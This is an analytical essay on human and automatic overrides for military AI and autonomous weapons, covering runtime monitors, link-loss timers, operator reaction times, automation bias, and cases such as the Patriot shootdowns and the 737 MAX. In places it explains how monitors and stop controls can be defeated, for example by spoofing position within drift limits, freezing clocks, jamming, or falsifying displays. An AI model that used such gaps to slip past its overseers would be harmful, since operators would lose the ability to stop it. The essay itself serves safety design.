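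A monitor also protects only in the directions its sensors cover. In an early version of the software, a bug sent both drones after the same target, and they collided even though their safety boards were working. Each board sensed obstacles with a single laser beam pointing forwards, and the drones approached each other from above, below and the side. The boards in these tests were programs running on the same computer as everything else. The planned hardware version would use separate analogue circuits, which an intruder in the software couldn't rewrite, but nobody has yet tested it against these attacks.

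*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test on a very small real vehicle, in which an attack altered the car's software as it drove. The car compared the software's fingerprint with the approved one, found the mismatch within 0.030 seconds and restored a trusted version 0.002 seconds later. The patrol drone would fly less than a metre in that time. Ten seconds after the attack began, the car stopped correctly at a stop sign. Like any fingerprint check, this one can miss an attack confined to running memory.

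### Limits a monitor can check

These monitors mostly enforce limits that engineers can write as numbers. For example, a computer can calculate the distance to a boundary from a position and a map with a few lines of arithmetic, and engineers can examine every line. Whether a target is lawful may depend on what a building is being used for today, whether the people inside are trying to surrender, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula can determine this from camera images. A monitor for lawfulness would need its own AI recogniser, and then it would no longer be the simple, provable part of the system.

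Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the general problem that safety rules refer to objects and their relations while sensors deliver raw signals, and the connection between the two is often incomplete in open surroundings. They argue that better perception alone can't remove this uncertainty, and propose checking the AI's outputs independently wherever engineers can specify what a correct output is. This seems right, but such checks would not cover most of the law of targeting.

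Even fairly explicit rules are hard to enforce when they concern the mission rather than the vehicle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes tests in which a simulated car received faulty orders to skip checkpoints, enter restricted zones or use up its fuel. A standard Simplex monitor, which watched for collisions, detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted the mission's progress raised this to 73%, but it detected only 59% of the faults, and the car still entered restricted zones in 15% of runs, down from 31%. The tests involved no attacker, and the monitor's map already contained every checkpoint and zone.

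Designers can encode some legal judgements as map boundaries before the mission. Officers and lawyers draw the permitted area and list the coordinates of hospitals, schools and other protected sites, and the monitor blocks any shot that would land outside that area or on a listed site. The monitor can do this check reliably, but the check doesn't cover protected sites missing from the list, such as a school that opened after the list was made.

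The headquarters recommender has no physical motion to monitor, so its automatic override has to rely entirely on rules like these. It could block any recommendation that is based on old data or names a target near a protected site, and suspend the whole list if one type of building appears six times in two hours. These rules remove only some of the targets that are obviously unlawful or lack good supporting evidence, and they don't establish that the remaining targets are lawful.

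### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots already fly with a machine override. Hard turns can make a pilot black out or lose track of which way is up, and a jet that is working properly may then fly into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the high-performance controller and the automatic pull-up is the safety controller.

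The US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. AFRL, which helped develop the system, attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to ground collisions and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. Sources differ on the share of aircraft lost this way. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, puts it at 26%, but an older AFRL article says roughly half of F-16 losses.

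More air forces are acquiring the system. Lockheed Martin, which developed it with the laboratory, is to supply it for Israel's F-16s under a deal worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026). After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's military wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster delivery, Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reported. The US side released new flight software for testing that July.

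Pilots accept the system largely because it almost never makes an unnecessary or badly timed intervention, which engineers call a "nuisance". *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive". The system waits until the last moment and then pulls hard, because an earlier, gentler manoeuvre would interrupt a pilot who had meant to fly low. This is the Simplex rule with very little spare margin, and it works because engineers know precisely how an F-16 pulls up.

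*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists further requirements. The pilot must be able to interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or if a subsystem it relies on has failed.

That last requirement makes sense with a pilot on board, who can carry on flying. An uncrewed drone has nobody on board to take over, so its override must still do something sensible when its inputs fail. Auto GCAS also relies on GPS, according to AFRL, and its designers had inattentive or unconscious pilots in mind. Its record is strong evidence that a machine can safely overrule a human within narrow physical limits, but not that it would do so correctly with a spoofed position.

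### When the link goes silent

This kind of monitor does not trigger an override when a drone stays inside its area but nobody is in contact with it. Designers handle that case with a timer, which the drone restarts whenever it receives an authenticated heartbeat. If the timer runs out, the override begins.

The designer then has to decide what the system should do when it loses contact with the human. If it stops, anyone with a jammer can stop it. If it continues, the human can stop it only when the enemy isn't jamming the link. Better cryptography doesn't help, because it can't authenticate a message that never arrives.

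A longer timer causes fewer false alarms but lets a hijacked or malfunctioning drone fly longer while nobody can stop it. The patrol drone flies 75 metres during three missing heartbeats and 1.5 kilometres during a minute of silence.

Some of the dilemma disappears if a system's functions can respond differently to silence from the operator. The patrol drone already works this way, holding fire long before it turns for home. A jammer can still stop it from shooting, but can't make it crash or shoot at a target the operator would have ruled out.

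The timer also needs a clock that an attacker can't tamper with. Borghoff and colleagues tested this on the part of their safety board that rejects old sensor readings. When they held the board's clock at zero, the board could not determine whether any reading was fresh, so it vetoed every command and kept a healthy drone on the ground in all ten runs. When they froze the clock at a believable time, the board did not detect that the sensors had stopped and kept accepting their last readings. They did not test a heartbeat timer, but it should fail in the same way, because with a frozen clock the measured time since the last heartbeat would not increase. They recommend an independent timer on the safety board itself.

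### Limits on time, area and actions

A designer can let the system continue under restrictions, as a middle option between stopping and carrying on regardless. The table applies three such restrictions to the patrol drone after it loses its link.

| Restriction | What it depends on | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time: patrol for ten more minutes, then leave | A clock the attacker can't stop | The drone can cross its whole square in under seven minutes, so the limit alone does little to control where it goes |
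| Area: stay inside the square | A trustworthy position | If satellite navigation is also lost, half an hour of inertial drift requires a 600-metre margin, which leaves 77% of the area |
| Actions: fly and record, but never fire | A lock on the weapon that the AI can't open | Nobody can list every situation in advance, and an entry such as "attack radars" relies on the recogniser |

Time limits can apply to human approvals as well. In the coastal simulation, a confirmed threat expired after 10 seconds unless the sensors confirmed it again, and a human's approval expired after 15 seconds. When the approval came 10 seconds after the first confirmation, the drones launched in all 20 runs. When it came after 20 seconds, they never launched, because the confirmation had expired. These limits prevent an old approval from starting an attack after the scene has changed, but they left the supervisor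 only about 18 seconds to decide. Borghoff and colleagues advise designers to base the limits on how long people need to think as well as how often the sensors report.

Limits on a system's actions are most reliable when they require no judgement about the outside world. "Do not release the weapon" can be enforced with a switch, and engineers can check that it is off. "Finish an attack that the operator has already approved" is more permissive, and US policy sets a similar limit for semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact. This rule leaves the choice of target to a human, but it still depends on the weapon following the right vehicle, and nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up alongside.

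For a patrol drone, a sensible combination would be to let it fly and record inside a reduced square for ten minutes, without firing. The army would lose some chances to fire, and the enemy could move more freely while the jamming lasts. But a ship that holds fire during a missile attack could be sunk, and an enemy would very likely start jamming just before attacking. The ship's designers might let it keep firing after a link loss, but only at objects inside a set zone that are approaching faster than a set speed. A simple monitor can check both conditions, but they are not foolproof. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a friendly Tornado after mistaking it for a missile.

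### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has pushed designers firmly towards drones that continue their attack after losing contact with the pilot. Pilots steer many of the small attack drones there by live video over a radio link. Both armies jam these links heavily, and the signal often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone flies low or nears a jammer protecting the target. A drone that aborted its attack whenever it lost the link would seldom hit its target.

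One response to jamming has been to replace the drone's radio link with an optical fibre that unreels behind it. Jammers can't disrupt the fibre, so the pilot can steer or abort until impact, but the spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break. Another response is software that locks on to an object the pilot has picked and steers the final stretch by itself. Developers have also worked on camera-based navigation for when satellite signals fail.

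An operator can still stop a drone under jamming if it is controlled through a fibre-optic cable, but not if it relies on lock-on software after its link fails. Over a short distance, this loss of control is limited. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in about 17 seconds, and a pilot picked the target shortly before. If the same drone flew the last 10 kilometres alone, it would be in the air for more than five minutes with nobody able to stop it, and the street around the target might have changed considerably since the pilot saw it.

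Checks inside the machine matter more as that stretch gets longer. Borghoff and colleagues reviewed public descriptions of several recent military drone programmes, including Helsing's HX-2 attack drone and Anduril's Lattice software for coordinating uncrewed vehicles. They found little evidence of a physically separate safeguard that could veto unsafe commands once an attacker had compromised the mission software.

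## Overrides triggered by a human, and who decides when human and machine disagree

The automatic overrides described so far can keep a drone inside a boundary or lock its weapon when the link fails, but they cannot determine whether a target is lawful and have no basis for rejecting an order with valid credentials. A person therefore has to be able to stop the machine by hand. People react more slowly than automated monitors, though, and a manual stop only works if it comes before the missile is launched.

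### The stop command, step by step

Stopping a drone by human command takes eight steps. A check running on the drone or at the console raises a warning. The operator notices it, judges how serious it is, and either has the authority to act or gets it from a superior. The console then authenticates the command, the radio link transmits it, and the drone executes it and sends back a confirmation.

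Confirmation comes after the stop has taken effect, so it does not count against the deadline. It does tell the operator whether to try again by another route. Grouping the other steps, the stop works only if

warning + noticing + judgment + sending + execution < time to harm

Here, judgment includes getting authority, and sending includes authentication and transmission. Time to harm runs from the start of the interference to the last moment when a stop can still prevent the damage.

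Suppose the patrol drone has announced a military truck as its target and started its 15-second countdown. With 12 seconds left, false image data makes the target marker jump to a bus. All the times in the table are invented.

| Step | Time | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning: software flags the jumping marker | 2 s | A more sensitive alarm, which will also sound falsely more often |
| Noticing: the operator looks up from another screen | 5 s | A loud sound, or fewer drones per operator |
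| Judgment: the operator decides, and asks a superior | 8 s | Practice, and authority to stop without asking |
| Sending: the console signs and transmits the order | 1 s | Very little to gain |
| Execution: a lock closes on the weapon | 1 s | Faster hardware, for a fraction of a second |

The total is 2 + 5 + 8 + 1 + 1 = 17 seconds, so the drone fires five seconds before the stop takes effect. The operator accounts for most of that time. A loud alarm might cut noticing to two seconds. An operator who may stop the drone without asking permission, and who has practised holding fire whenever a marker jumps, might need four seconds to judge instead of eight. Together, these changes would cut the total to 10 seconds, and the stop would take effect two seconds before the drone was due to fire.

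Even then, some stops will come too late, because people's times vary. If the total time follows a bell curve with an average of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, about one stop in six takes longer than 12 seconds.

Engineers of self-driving cars use much the same condition. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* adds up the time a driver needs to react, take the controls and steady the car, and compares the total with the time left before the car gets too close to a hazard. If the driver needs more time than is left, the car strengthens its warning and starts an automatic response such as braking.

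The patrol drone could do something similar by pausing its countdown whenever a warning sounds. The warning takes two seconds and the lock takes one, for a total of three seconds, which is well inside the limit. The operator can then spend 13 seconds, or ten minutes, deciding whether to let the drone continue. However, a real target may drive away during the pause, and a ship under missile attack could not safely use such a pause at all.

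In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) recommend combining human supervision with limits on the weapon, such as what it may attack and for how long, and on its surroundings, such as using it only where there are no civilians. These limits matter most when a supervisor would take too long to intervene, because they do not depend on anyone reacting in time.

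For the headquarters recommender, the same condition applies over minutes and hours. If a strike follows 30 minutes after an officer approves it, and an analyst takes two hours to notice the corrupted list, any strikes approved in the first 90 minutes will already have happened. At 200 recommendations a day, that period covers about a dozen. Preventing those strikes would require an earlier warning rather than a faster stop button.

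### How long people take

The best measurements of how quickly people take over from a machine come from driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, found that average takeover times across studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers, the averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

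A drone designer should not adopt the 2.72-second figure without adjustment. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* defines takeover time as ending when manual driving starts, which may be before the driver understands the situation. Takeover times also vary widely. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing urgent was happening. Eriksson and Stanton argued for publishing the full distribution of times, because an average hides a few very slow responses.

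Quick reactions are not necessarily good ones. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. In another study it summarises, drivers understood their situation best with 16 to 30 seconds' warning.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would exempt defences that have to fire faster. The group argues that people cannot form even a minimal understanding in less than about three seconds, and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about seven. It presents five seconds as a bare minimum, and it seems to be no more than that, since the operator in the example would not yet have noticed the warning. The driving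 study that favoured 16 seconds or more also suggests that extra time may keep helping for longer than the group assumes.

### What the screen has to show

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) explains that an interface has to let operators monitor a weapon and override it. When the weapon is far away, operators also depend on the interface for nearly everything they know about it. An attacker who falsifies the display can therefore prevent an override without disabling the stop button, because the operator will see no reason to press it.

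The display should show the evidence behind each conclusion, so that operators can see when it conflicts. The spoofed drone, for example, appeared in the middle of its square while it was really three kilometres outside. A map that blends all the position data into one marker hides that conflict. A better map would show the satellite and inertial positions as separate markers, with a circle around the inertial one for its possible drift. After half an hour of flight that circle has a radius of 600 metres, so a satellite marker three kilometres away would clearly show that something had failed. A spoofer who shifted the satellite position slowly enough to keep it inside the circle would still go unnoticed.

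The screen should also show raw video beside the recogniser's label, so that the operator can see when a bus has been labelled "truck". Each item should show its source and age, because a frozen picture of an empty road looks the same as live video of one. When three reports come from one radar, the screen should group them as a single piece of evidence.

The stop control needs its own hardware and indicator light. The light should take its signal directly from the weapon's lock, because the attacker may have altered the mission software. Protecting the stop command on its way to the drone is a separate problem.

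Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI system's reasoning add complexity, which can weaken human control. An operator with eight seconds to decide cannot study six panels, so the screen should probably put the most serious conflict in the middle and leave the rest for someone with more time.

### Why operators defer to machines or lose track of them

Good evidence on a screen helps only if the operator acts on it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, and experiments have produced alarming examples. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a series of eight pictures, each for 0.65 seconds and each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark. Participants said what the mark had been, heard a robot's opinion, answered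 again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

Participants did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely better than chance, after the robot disagreed. Participants who kept their answers had been more confident in them initially. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to copy real targeting procedures, and a person relying only on a fading memory has some reason to listen to a second opinion.

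People seem to do better when they can check the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. In the easier trials, the picture showed enough to tell whether the aircraft was friendly. The public abandoned their own answer for wrong AI advice in 9% of these trials. The 9% is a share of all these trials, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate was higher among trials in which the AI was wrong.

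Across all the trials, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They also gave more weight to an adviser when told it had been extensively tested, which made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but say they cannot prove it. Part of the gap may simply be because the cadets needed less advice, since they got 77% of the aircraft right in the practice rounds and the public got only 52%.

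Reliable machines can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators may also stop following events when they have little to do. The ICRC also describes a "moral buffer", in which a person shifts responsibility for a decision onto the machine.

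In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working on US Army air defence. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, and notes that operators who have lost track of events are slower to spot a problem and to act on it. A general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Simulators help but rarely reproduce the extreme situations in which the operator's skill matters most.

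### The Patriot shootdowns

In the best-known wartime example, the crew of an Army Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003, killing both airmen. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time at ten seconds, but the inquiry is the better authority.

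The crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer's definition of such a missile was very broad, and the Tornado fit that definition as it descended to land. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply, most likely because the transponder had lost power without warning the airmen. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

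If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But the Ministry of Defence found that Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. After 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, some of the skills officers needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had also "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

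Eleven days later, after the Army had put its launchers on standby, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake, as did another battery seconds later. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch.

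In Hawley's version, radar interference had produced a track where there was no missile, and the officer in charge meant only to get the launchers ready. The interceptor searched for the missile and found the jet instead. Hawley does not say the interference was deliberate, but an enemy who could produce such a track on purpose would not need to break into the Patriot's software.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, almost certainly successfully. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period. If a system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would then be wrong, and a crew that trusted every alarm would eventually fire at a friendly aircraft.

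Patriot's automatic mode was poorly suited to such crowded skies. Hawley traces the mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit by mistake. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees but doubts that formal control achieves much, since an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. After the war, the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications but did not lengthen training substantially. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

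### Three rules for disagreement

A rule must be set in advance for who prevails when the human and the machine disagree. The simplest rule is that the human always prevails. Another lets the machine prevail within narrow limits, as when a fighter jet automatically pulls up to avoid hitting the ground. Under a third, anyone may stop the system, but several parties must agree before it continues. The table shows how each rule handles a forged human command, a compromised machine and a mistaken human.

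| Rule | Forged human command | Compromised machine reports that all is well | Mistaken human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human always prevails | The drone obeys the attacker | The operator can stop it but sees no reason to | The mistake takes effect |
| Machine prevails within limits | The drone refuses only orders that would break a limit | If the attacker also controls the monitor, the operator may be locked out | The monitor blocks mistakes that would break a limit |
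| Anyone may stop, several must agree to continue | A forged "stop" works, but a forged "fire" needs other approvals | The machine's approval is not enough | A mistaken "stop" works, but a mistaken "fire" needs other approvals |

Giving the human the final say is appealing because a person can notice things that no designer foresaw, but it assumes that the command really came from a person and that the person is right. A rule that always favours the human would not have prevented the US cruiser *Vincennes* from shooting down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

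Letting the machine prevail works well where engineers can check the limit it enforces, as with the runtime assurance monitors that keep a drone inside its area. A forged order to leave the area then fails even if the attacker has valid credentials. But the monitor itself may be wrong or under the attacker's control, so the human needs a way to disconnect it, preferably a physical switch. If an attacker can reach that switch, forged commands become a problem again. On a piloted aircraft the switch can be in the cockpit, but a drone has nobody on board to use one.

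The most cautious rule is to continue only if every party agrees, and its error rates can look attractive. Suppose a shot needs approval from three parties: the operator, a second officer and an independent sensor check. If each misses one bad shot in ten, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each also wrongly objects to 2% of good shots, the rule blocks about 6% of them, which many commanders would accept.

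But that calculation assumes that the three parties make mistakes independently. The Patriot batteries and their command centre all made the same mistake about the F/A-18, and their agreement reinforced it. If one false radar track fools all three parties, their approvals protect no better than a single check, which lets through one bad shot in ten. The approvals have to rest on different evidence, such as radar for one party and video for another.

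Because a single objection is enough to stop the system, an enemy who can forge one can easily disarm it. This matters more when stopping is more dangerous. For the patrol drone, a combination of the rules seems best. Either the operator or the machine can stop a shot, firing requires both, and the boundary monitor overrides steering commands from either. For a ship's missile defence, where holding fire can be fatal, it makes more sense to require more than one person to switch it off.

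### One bad sensor: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner show what can happen when software takes precedence over pilots based on little evidence. The software, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when the wings seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS, an automated flight-control system, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up. Five seconds after they stopped correcting, MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

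On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a sensor failed shortly after take-off. The pilots switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail surface, as Boeing's procedure required. At their speed, the air pressed so hard on the tail that they could not move it with the manual wheel. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The pilots could override MCAS at any time by cutting off the motor, but they had little time to do so. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know what they were trying to counteract. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

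Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once per event, and never so strongly that the pilots can't counter it by pulling back. All three changes would suit a military override, since an enemy who can falsify one sensor could cause the Lion Air fault on purpose. But staying off is safe only when a pilot can keep flying the aircraft, as with the fighters' ground-collision system.

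### Who answers for a mistaken override

Suppose the operator stops the patrol drone because of a warning that proves false, and the truck the drone was about to hit goes on to attack a checkpoint. People disagree about whether to punish the operator.

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and law student Carolyn Sharp assume that armies will one day use fully autonomous weapons that comply with the law, but argue that humans must still be able to step in. Their example is a Soviet officer during the Cold War whose computer showed an American missile attack and rated the data as highly reliable. He declined to report the attack, and the alarm turned out to be false. They also argue that a commander cannot be responsible for what a weapon does when it goes astray if the commander cannot turn it off.

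They then argue that the person who steps in must be accountable. Nobody should be punished for an intervention that was justified in the circumstances, whatever the result. But someone who wrongly stops a weapon that was working properly, or causes it to act unlawfully, should bear responsibility.

One objection is that the threat of punishment discourages the interventions that Jensen and Sharp want. They predict that operators will hesitate to contradict a machine that is usually right. An operator who also fears a court martial will hesitate longer. The exception for justified decisions helps only if operators trust investigators who already know the outcome to apply it fairly.

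The Patriot cases give operators some reason for doubt. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 shootdown for failing to stop the engagement. He calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry listed faults in the classification criteria, rules, training and equipment. If the people who set up the system are mostly responsible, punishing the operator will not fix much.

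Jensen and Sharp could fairly answer that an override without any accountability is open to abuse. An operator might carelessly stop weapons that soldiers depend on, and those soldiers could die as a result. Jensen and Sharp's argument is also stronger for overrides that make a weapon fire than for those that stop it. A human who makes a weapon fire at something it had rightly left alone may be responsible for an unlawful attack. Mistakenly stopping a weapon is not an attack, so it will rarely break the law of armed conflict, although it could still breach a soldier's duty under national military law.

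The law already allows for honest mistakes. In 1948, a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him. They were not, but the judges assessed his decision by how the situation appeared to him at the time. By that standard, an operator who reasonably believed a false warning should not be punished for acting on it.

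Investigators can apply this standard only if they know what the operator saw. After a cyber attack, the stored sensor data may differ from what was on the screen. The console therefore needs to keep a protected record of the display itself, including each warning and when it appeared.

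## What the system does after an override, and how it returns to service

When an override stops an AI system from doing one thing, the machine has to do something else. A driverless truck can usually stop where it is, but a drone that switches itself off falls on whatever is below, and a warship that switches off its guns may be sunk. No fallback state is safe for every system, because each one protects some people and puts others at risk.

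| Fallback | What it needs | What it protects | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation | A working link and an operator with time to answer | People near a wrongly chosen target | Troops who need the shot now |
| Hold fire but keep moving | A weapon lock that the AI can't open | Civilians and friendly forces | Troops who were counting on the weapon |
| Drop the suspect sensor | A second sensor, and good reason to think the first is wrong | The mission | The machine, to errors in the remaining sensor |
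| Hand over to manual control | A link, a trained pilot and true data | Everyone, from faulty software | Everyone, to slow reactions and false displays |
| Loiter | Fuel and a safe place to circle | The chance of regaining contact | The aircraft, to enemy fire |
| Return | Reliable navigation | The aircraft and its secrets | The base, if the aircraft is still under attack |
| Land | Flat ground that the aircraft can recognise | People who might be under a crash | The aircraft, to capture |
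| Shut down | A machine that is harmless when off | Other systems connected to it | Anyone who depends on it |
| Render the weapon harmless | A fuse or lock that nobody can reset in flight | Anyone near a crash or a captured weapon | Troops who need the weapon later in the flight |

Designers can combine these responses. Asking for confirmation and holding fire are good first steps because an operator can reverse them within seconds, while landing in a field usually ends the mission.

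Manual control works best when a pilot is already standing by. In *Hacking Drones*, Wesson and Humphreys (2013) describe a 2012 test in which their laboratory's false GPS signals sent a drone towards the desert floor, and an operator took manual control just in time. A month earlier, a reconnaissance drone in South Korea had crashed into its control station, killing an engineer and wounding two operators. North Korean jamming probably started the trouble, but the operators' mistakes contributed.

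Operators commonly program a drone to fly home after a set time without a link, such as 30 seconds, but this works only if its navigation and software are still working. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link, failed to follow its return instructions because of a software fault, and flew into restricted airspace over Washington. Operators took half an hour to regain control. Wesson and Humphreys wrote that no satisfactory solution existed for a drone that loses both GPS and its control link.

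A fallback also has to start early enough to work. In Tsai and Hariri's simulated driving tests, one monitor checked only the car's current state. It switched to a cautious fallback about 30 times per run, yet the car completed no more missions than it did with no monitor. Another monitor, which looked ahead, did much better with about five switches per run.

### Five systems compared

| System | Sensible first response | What that depends on | Cost of ceasing to attack |
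|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol drone | Hold fire, then return | A weapon lock, and navigation good enough to get home | Some targets escape |
| Munition already in flight | Ignore satellite signals and continue, or steer to an empty spot and disarm | A good position at release | It still lands somewhere |
| Ship's missile defence | Keep firing, but only at fast objects approaching inside a set zone | Radar data that the attacker has not altered | The next missile may hit the ship |
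| Drone swarm | Exclude the suspect drone, while the others hold fire and spread out | A separate safety controller on every drone | Some targets escape |
| Headquarters recommender | Withdraw the list and choose targets by hand | Skilled staff and clean data | Fewer strikes, and later ones |

Ceasing fire is the cautious choice for the patrol drone because usually nothing will hit its operators in the next ten seconds, and another aircraft can look for the truck.

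A ship under missile attack does not have that time. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can shoot down missiles without a human command, never fired. In the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain said the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. The crew were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit.

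The *Stark* was not under cyber attack, but an override that restricted its gun would have left the ship in much the same state. According to an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the gun might have stopped both missiles if it had been on automatic and the ship had turned its side to the attacker. The gun might also have failed, since the missiles may have approached along the edge of its blind zone.

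In January 2024 a Phalanx gun saved the destroyer USS *Gravely* by shooting down a Houthi missile within a nautical mile of the ship (Military Times, 2024). *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of one Houthi cruise missile as around 1,100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the missile would have hit the *Gravely* in about six seconds. The drone operator in the earlier example needed ten seconds to stop a shot even after training, so a fallback that required a person to approve each shot would have been too slow to protect the ship.

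The *Stark* also carried launchers for chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses a missile's radar. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, chaff could have worked even if the crew had fired it very late. Chaff can't shoot down an airliner, so a designer could sensibly leave it on automatic when the gun's target data are in doubt.

A bomb that has left its aircraft can't return or wait for instructions. The U.S. Air Force says that half of its JDAM guided bombs land within 5 metres of the aim point when they have GPS. Without GPS, that distance grows to as much as 30 metres, for flights of up to 100 seconds and with a good position from the aircraft at release. If it is the full 30 metres and the misses follow a bell curve, one bomb in seven lands more than 50 metres away, compared with practically none when GPS works. Continuing without the satellite receiver may therefore be acceptable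 for an ammunition dump in open country, but not for a target 50 metres from a school. In the second case, it would be better for the bomb to steer to an empty spot chosen before release and disarm itself. It would still hit the ground hard, and someone would have to deal with the unexploded bomb.

In a swarm, every drone needs its own fallback. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives each member a verified safety controller and its own switching logic, so the others stay protected if one fails. The drones can still collide if they all stop using satellite navigation. Two that start 100 metres apart and each drift towards the other at 20 metres a minute could meet in two and a half minutes. Moving to different heights straight away would keep them apart, because a barometer measures height without satellites.

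### Choosing targets by hand

Shutting down the headquarters recommender won't cause an aircraft to crash, but people then have to do its work. Suppose an analyst takes three hours to build one recommendation from raw reports, and 12 analysts each work eight hours a day. They would produce 32 recommendations a day instead of 200. Commanders need to decide beforehand which targets can wait. Otherwise, the staff will be tempted to skip checks or switch the system back on too soon.

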